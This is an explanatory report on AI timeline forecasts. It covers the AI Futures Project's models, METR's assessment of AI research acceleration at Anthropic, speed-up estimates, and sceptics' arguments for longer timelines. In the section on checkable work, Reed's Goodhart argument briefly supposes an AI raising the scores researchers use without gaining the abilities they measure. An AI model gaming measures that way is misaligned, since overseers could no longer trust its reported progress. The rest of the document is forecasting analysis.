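The August version links revenue to capability instead of time. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the model, a slowdown in data-centre construction would therefore slow growth in both the index and revenue. The August version predicts that Anthropic's tenfold annual growth will slow soon, and uses current rates of five- to sevenfold a year.

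They still had to guess how much a company would earn when it first had an AC. If revenue grew sixfold a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would reach $500 billion in 15 months and $5 trillion in 31, so a guess that is off by a factor of ten moves the date by more than a year. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as when a company shifts chips from research to serving customers.

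### The August forecasts

Each author weighted the three methods and then adjusted the result for whatever the model leaves out. All these dates for an AC assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
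| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple uplift calculation with his own inputs, mainly because the full model's doubling time shortens as AI takes over the remaining coding tasks. The authors share a model and largely the same evidence, but their medians differ by more than two years and their 90% dates by 40. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. (The group moved its dates forward again in November.)

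### Grading AI 2027

The detailed predictions in *AI 2027* gave the group another way to estimate a date. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

A step that the scenario places 21 months after publication would come 28 months after it at 75% of the scenario's pace, and 35 months after it at 60%. The group used this scaling to calculate that an AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

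The clearest early miss was on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. The scenario had AI solving 85% of them by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months late, although its revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Uplift was also behind the prediction, largely because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

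In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a national priority. The group saw no sign of this. The scenario's largest error by August was predicting that the public would care more about AI, but a survey showed no increase. Public attention has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, so this error probably shouldn't count when judging the predicted pace of progress.

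The overall percentage depends on choices like this one. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, but averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. For time horizons, progress was 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but only 66% of the pace in the published graph that titotal had criticised. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, though they published the predictions and scores in a spreadsheet.

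Even a perfect grade for 2025 and 2026 would be little evidence for the scenario's boldest claim, that research speeds up enormously once AI can do all the coding, because the grading covers only the period before that. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

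### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same AC date, and that the grading of *AI 2027* gave a similar one. He had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would give, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

The agreement would be strong evidence if the three methods' errors were independent. If each estimate is typically wrong by 12 months, the average of the three would then typically be wrong by about seven. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is still typically wrong by about 11 months, and the estimates should agree closely whether or not the date is right.

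A high correlation is likely. Horizons, uplift and revenue all depend on improvements in the same few AI models. In the full model, each method only sets the capability level at which an AC arrives, and the same equations turn that level into a date. If those equations overestimate the growth of computing power, all three dates will be too early.

The same person also chose the uncertain inputs. Someone who already believes that an AC is about two years away will tend to find a revenue target plausible if companies could reach it in about two years, even without calculating the date. Kokotajlo's AGI median stayed between 2027 and 2030 from November 2020 to January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's record of past forecasts, and the first version of the model dates only from late 2024. He may have been right early, but the three methods can't show that if his inputs reflect the same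 belief. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he set his.

Still, the agreement shows that Kokotajlo's early date did not come only from the disputed accelerating curve for time horizons, since the uplift method depends much less on acceleration and gives a similar date. The group could learn more by asking people with different expectations to choose the inputs before anyone runs the model. The closest example is the 2025 FutureSearch exercise, in which outsiders using the same framework got a date four or five years later.

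The group's forecasters haven't converged either. In August, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything was less than two and a half years away, yet his and Lifland's dates had not moved closer together. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

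## Evidence from inside AI companies that AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, extrapolating at the old pace gives too late a date. A milestone four years away at the old pace is two years away if the pace doubles and stays there, and about 15 months away if the pace has already doubled and keeps doubling every year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

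Forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research. Until autumn 2026, outsiders had little evidence about this speedup beyond public benchmark scores and what the companies chose to disclose.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's research from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team reviewed scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

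The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

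When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's two possible explanations. AECI may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, and the true figure would be closer to 1.4. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own scores are more reliable.

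Epoch AI's public index had stayed close to its post-2024 trend over roughly the same period, but METR could see models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos. Anthropic may also have started behind its rivals, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the industry's best model does. METR warned that Anthropic's slow earlier growth could have inflated the estimate.

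METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, without decisive evidence, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves about AI's share. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

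Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", so a reader with full access might still not reach METR's figures.

The weight the assessment deserves therefore depends on how far a reader trusts METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also needs companies' goodwill to get this kind of access again. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

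In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version that METR read gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), whereas critics usually suspect AI companies of overstating it.

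The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

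### From a doubled pace to ten times faster researchers

Researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic gains. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Suppose algorithms used to provide a share a of the growth in effective compute, and the overall pace rises by a factor P. Algorithms must then improve

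1 + (P − 1) / a

times as fast as before. For a doubled pace, that is 3 times if a is one half and 2.5 times if a is two thirds. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so that research output is the square root of labour times the square root of compute (a Cobb–Douglas function). She also assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. Labour then has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, so a 2- to 3-fold speed-up requires a 4- to 9-fold rise in labour.

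Cotra's last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy improvements faster, and Anthropic can't hire people quickly enough to compensate, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace doubled. The faster pace has already lasted several months, so she raises her estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

A tenfold speed-up is worth far more than ten times the staff, because people in a larger team get in one another's way. Cotra compares such a speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ryan Greenblatt uses the same kind of measure, which he calls serial labour acceleration, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was then providing even a fourfold acceleration.

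The squaring makes Cotra's answer very sensitive to the pace METR measured. The next table applies her method with *a* set to one half, before adjusting for harder ideas. The last column drops the assumption that compute for experiments stayed on trend.

| Overall pace | Algorithmic pace needed | Labour speed-up needed | Same, with twice the trend level of compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
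| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x | 1.3x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x | 2.9x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | 4.5x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x | 12.5x |

If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the baseline, the figure for all developers, AI alone has raised it to about 1.3 times, and researchers need to be only 2.6 times as fast. METR's data are compatible with both.

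### Self-reports and controlled trials

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10x is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in October, a speed-up of about 12x from the company's internal models. That figure comes from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji. METR gave the polls little weight because the answers reflected little thought. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

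Such answers can be unreliable, as METR had found in a controlled trial in 2025. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at 0.84 times their speed without it, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5.

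Those developers had the AI of early 2025, so the trial is poor evidence of how useful AI is now. It is better evidence of how reliable self-reports are, because people who had just finished the work could not tell a slowdown from a speed-up. But dividing a larger claim such as 12x by the trial's error of 1.5x to get 8x would not be a sound correction, because the error might be much bigger for a figure that nobody has tested.

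METR's follow-up trial, by contrast, probably underestimated the speed-up. METR (2026) found that the trial was missing many of the most active AI users and the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. It attributed this mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, though it had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The low end of that estimate was the 1.04x that Kokotajlo used. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so a trial of this kind may never detect a tenfold speed-up.

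AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This could happen if people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing by hand.

Counting code avoids self-reports but has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa converted this into a speed-up for researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding, the Cobb–Douglas rule gives a speed-up of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the speed-up is 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also needs twice as many lines for the same task, the real increase in coding output is fourfold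 and the speed-up is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) tests the large speed-up estimates by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, which showed that a sevenfold labour speed-up could account for an AI-driven pace of about 1.6 times. He now finds sevenfold implausible. By his calculation, if the speed-up were sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than its best models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. The 98% figure fits a rule in which output rises with the square root of headcount, so making researchers seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many.

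OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or compute they would give up to have the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. If a team's labour scales with the square root of its headcount, a team that keeps 60% of its people keeps about 77% of its labour, so the newest AI is equivalent to a speed-up of 1/0.77, or about 1.3x. Tadepalli gets a similar figure from the compute answer. In Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses, a 1.3x speed-up would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher.

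GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the 1.3x measures only what newer models have added. That suits METR's question, which also compared the present with 2025, but Cotra's 10x is closer to AI's total effect. If GPT-5.2 was worth 1.5x, the total at OpenAI would be about 2x, still far below 10x. The answers are also self-reports from a different company about a hypothetical trade. They are more considered than an emoji response, though, and the error would have to be large for the true figure to be 10x.

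The complaint about self-reports doesn't apply to METR's own estimate, because the 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, not the polls. Cotra's 10x loses some of its support. If the true labour speed-up is closer to 2x, something else must have contributed to the faster pace.

### How much research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these estimates.

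The share of the work Claude does differs from how much it speeds up the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest went on as before, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35x. To reach 10x, people would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast.

The share's growth is more striking than its level. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That projection assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, although a company would naturally automate the easiest ones first.

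OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, estimates that in October OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

These figures imply that the agents' 50% time horizon on OpenAI's real work was roughly three hours, less than a tenth of the about 40 hours that METR found on its own tasks that autumn. Agents that fail on half of three-hour tasks can still save a lot of time if they work in parallel and their failures are easy to spot. The agents' success rate also doubled in seven months, and they may have improved more than that, because researchers probably gave them harder work as they got better.

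### Compute for experiments, and Google's return

Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI's help does. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but it did not publicly rule out faster growth in the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli thinks such growth is extremely likely, because more productive researchers can make better use of extra chips and it would be strange for Anthropic not to provide them.

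In Greenblatt's model, doubling the compute for experiments relative to its trend multiplies the overall pace by 1.24, even if AI helps no more than before. Cotra's simpler rule gives nearly the same result, about 1.2. The doubling also halves the labour speed-up needed, as the last column of the table above shows.

METR's published evidence isn't enough to resolve this objection. METR may have been able to judge it from data that Anthropic redacted, and its guess of 80% may already account for it, but readers can't tell. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped.

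The forecast depends partly on whether AI's help or extra compute produced the faster pace. If AI's help did, better AI should increase the pace again. Extra compute won't do the same unless Anthropic can keep adding chips faster than before, which takes money and factories. The two causes are hard to separate because Anthropic might have moved chips to its researchers after AI made them more productive, and for that reason.

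Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which he had dismissed as a contender six months earlier because he thought stronger internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Google's Gemini 4 models then did very well on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If help from AI were now decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

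METR can't answer this either, because it studied only one company. But Google's return is weaker evidence than the OpenAI survey. Google could have caught up by using more compute or by learning from methods its rivals had already shown to work, and it may still be behind on unreleased models. Its return is mainly evidence against the idea that one company's lead would quickly become permanent, which is a separate question from how fast the whole industry is moving.

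### Forecasts of an SAR in 2027

The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates are the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. By 10 November, they all thought an SAR would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would follow before 2028.

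They used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent progress in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

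The agreement counts for less because all five methods draw on Anthropic's recent progress or on reports from inside the company. The last method also has its own weakness. In August the group's model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. To get February 2027, the group discarded the runs that disagreed with METR and took its date from the rest. If the model failed because its equations are wrong, the few runs that matched are not a reliable guide to what comes next. Also requiring the runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 times in May made the dates later.

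Such a surprising result should also cast some doubt on the measurement. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI has really raised the pace by 1.7 times or more. If METR had an 80% chance of reporting its result when that is true and a 10% chance when it is false, the forecaster's estimate should rise to 25%. If the chance of a false report were only 2%, the estimate should rise to about 63%. Both are large updates, but smaller than the forecaster would make by treating the 1.7 figure as certain. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and the lower reading of METR's data would be close to that.

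Others moved less far, or stated their forecasts differently. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. His forecast is very early, but it does not put his median in 2027. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after about 20 months, in the summer of 2028.

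Mowshowitz thinks the chance of an SAR in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's assessment, and many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

Tadepalli thinks METR's evidence is least informative about the step from an SAR to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that the resulting AI will quickly become superhuman at everything else, because developers may need data from other fields that faster research can't provide. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at an AI company, so its findings don't address this doubt. The AI Futures Project's model treats TED-AI as a later milestone in the same research process,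 so in that model any evidence that an SAR will arrive sooner is also evidence that TED-AI will.

Two forecasters could accept everything METR found and still disagree widely about whether TED-AI will arrive in 2027. If both give an SAR a 60% chance of arriving that year, and one thinks TED-AI would then have a 70% chance of following before the year ends, that forecaster's overall chance for TED-AI in 2027 is 42%, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. If the other puts the chance of TED-AI following that quickly at 20%, the overall chance is 12%.

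## The case for longer timelines

Many of the people who argue for AGI in the 2030s or later agree that AI is improving fast. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet he told Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that his median date for full automation is 2040. He puts the chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo, who argued the other side in that conversation, puts it above 50%.

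Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement for long on a fixed stock of chips and data. Other sceptics think AI lacks an ability that AGI needs, or that skill at tasks a program can check won't carry over to tasks that are hard to judge. Some also cite how slowly businesses adopt new technology, though that mostly affects when AI changes the economy, not when AGI will exist.

### Learning on the job

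In a June 2025 essay on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel wrote that he did not expect AGI soon because language models lacked continual learning, the ability to get steadily better at a job by doing it. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for social media, and he rated the models five out of ten at these short, simple tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

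He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes notes for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. In this analogy, longer instructions and automatic summaries of earlier sessions improve the notes but don't give the next student any practice.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He thought that if progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

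A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that the two of them disagreed seriously only about the second date. The co-author argued that once AI could do the coding and then the research, an invention that seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive within the same year. Greenblatt questioned the diagnosis. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning can do much the same. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs far more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree, and AI was improving at both.

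AI models learn much less efficiently than people do. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or roughly 3,000 lifetimes' worth. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, with that much computation, would be far more capable than any human. Greenblatt therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners. In that case, continual learning would not have to be achieved before AI research was automated.

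Two co-founders of OpenAI also made related arguments in autumn 2025. Ilya Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people". Andrej Karpathy had said in October that the promised "year of agents" would more likely take a decade, which points to about 2035. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern whom a manager would hire, as Willison notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. OpenAI announced its automated research intern eleven months later, but its agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October 2026. Few managers would keep a human intern with that record, though an agent may still be worth using because it costs little and can work all night.

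Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build AI that learns how the physical world works, because he thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. That claim could still prove right, since it is about what language models can ultimately achieve. The title of Marcus's 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was a claim about the near future, and deep learning's progress in the four years since has contradicted it.

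### Patel's change of date

Patel held to his view for more than a year. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but that the human-level version might take another five to ten years. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November he forecast that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He gives his reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

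In 2023 a leading AI model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. Two years ago Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields never connected them to discover anything. AI has since made such connections in hundreds of mathematical results.

Patel argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new theory matters more to them than another proved conjecture. An AI company mainly wants cheaper training or smarter models, and it can use a trick that nobody understands. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, so it may not need them to improve AI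 either.

Patel also cites evidence from inside the companies, including METR's assessment of Anthropic. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. These figures measure how much work researchers were giving to AI, but not how much they gained from it.

None of this evidence is about learning on the job, and Patel has not withdrawn his diagnosis. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he maintains that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he now expects the problem to be solved sooner, for essentially the reason given in the reply he received in June 2025. He thinks automated research will fit as much progress into one year as came between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took more than six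 years. At that speed, a problem that would have taken until 2032 to solve would take less than a year.

The continual-learning argument has therefore lost a prominent supporter, but no one has tested its main claim. A direct test would be whether an AI is clearly better at a particular job after six months than in its first week. METR's time horizons can't measure this improvement, because the AI starts each task afresh. Patel's test of the taxes isn't due until 2028.

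### From checkable work to everything else

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies, which once set out to build general intelligence, have converged on the narrower goal of automating coding and AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed doubts most forecasters' assumption that general superintelligence will follow soon after automated research, because an AI could become very good at raising the scores that AI researchers use without gaining the abilities those scores are meant to measure.

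In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the same idea into an economic model. They distinguish the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that raises economic output. Only the narrow one has to feed back into research, so it could accelerate while the broad one lagged. They think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

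The date of AGI depends on whichever required skill takes AI longest to acquire. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI needs five more doublings of ability in both coding and work that calls for judgement. If coding ability doubles every four months and judgement every twelve, coding will be ready in 20 months, but AGI will take five years. If coding improved twice as fast, AGI would still take five years unless the faster coding also sped up progress in judgement.

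Cindy Wu, commenting on Patel's essay, objected that someone has to define the measure that an AI is supposed to improve. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into a number that an AI can't game. Patel replied that researchers already have measures of general ability that don't depend on any one method. They can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also train an AI only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it works out general relativity. He added that methods developed for one task can work on others. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Likewise, AI companies first got reasoning models to work on school mathematics and simple programming.

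Patel's examples are good evidence that a method invented for one task will help with others, but not that it will help as much. Reasoning training did spread, though OpenAI's own test results and METR's judgement tasks suggest that its largest gains are still in mathematics and programming. But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, including many kinds of work that no program can score. The evidence so far fits partial transfer between tasks, which would delay broad ability relative to narrow ability but not prevent it.

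Sceptics have had to partly revise their view of what counts as narrow. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert found it hard to imagine language models taking another big step. He expected them to master some new tasks that year, but he was unsure which, apart from coding and controlling a computer by typed commands. By September, research mathematics was one of them. But computers can check proofs, so this result doesn't refute the transfer argument for work that has no similar check.

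### Diminishing returns

Lambert argued mainly that AI does help to improve AI, but not enough for a sudden takeoff. Naam made a similar case in September 2026 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay that the economist Noah Smith published on his blog, Noahpinion. Naam argued that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more resources and may require better AI. He used the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which allows a simple calculation.

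In that model, multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) raises a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 6.5 points. One point therefore takes e^(1/6.5), or about 1.17 times as much effective compute. If a company's training compute is fixed, its algorithms have to become 17% more efficient. In recent years research staff, chips for experiments and algorithmic efficiency have each grown roughly threefold a year, which suggests that effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep the pace steady. If a company stopped adding people and chips, then, every one-point improvement in its AI would have to make its research 17% more productive. (Cunningham and colleagues give 15%, which is the same threshold in logarithmic terms.)

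The next table shows what happens above and below the threshold, if the first point takes a month and research output is proportional to effort:

| Research productivity gained with each point | Time taken by the eleventh point |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 months |
| 9% | 2 months |
| 17% | 1 month |
| 25% | 2 weeks |

The best estimate Cunningham and colleagues could make was that engineers speed up by 9% for each point a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over that period the reported speed-up for Anthropic's engineers went from little or none to 4x, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate, and research output rises by less than the engineers' speed-up.

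The gap between 9% and 17% is uncertain because the 17% threshold relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The threshold falls to about 10% with the sixfold figure that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so research effort has also grown faster than the model assumes. Correcting for that would raise the threshold again.

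The estimate of AI's contribution is just as unstable. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The record index score rises by about eight points in that time, so the gain would be about 15% a point, close to the original threshold. OpenAI researchers' answers implied that the models released since GPT-5.2 gave only a 1.3x speed-up, or about 2% a point over roughly 12 points. Naam also concludes from OpenAI's data that the loop is weak, but Anthropic's surveys would support nearly the opposite conclusion.

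Even a weak feedback loop, with AI speeding up AI research, can bring AGI early if companies keep adding people and chips, because AI's help adds to the growth that produced the existing trend. Diminishing returns are an argument against explosive progress, but they support a forecast of AGI in the 2040s only if growth in people and chips also slows.

### Chips, experiments and data

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed somewhat. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The total in use has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). But that total accumulates from past sales, so its growth eventually slows to match growth in sales.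 *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts the latest annual growth in total computing power at 2.6-fold, so most of that slowdown may already have happened.

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, but it can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If the largest training run used 1% of the world's AI computing power today, and both kept growing at their current rates, the largest run would need all of that power in eight and a half years. Developers would probably run out of money first. Patel argued in 2025 that the yearly chance of AGI should therefore fall steeply after 2030. He thought the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s if AGI had not arrived by 2030.

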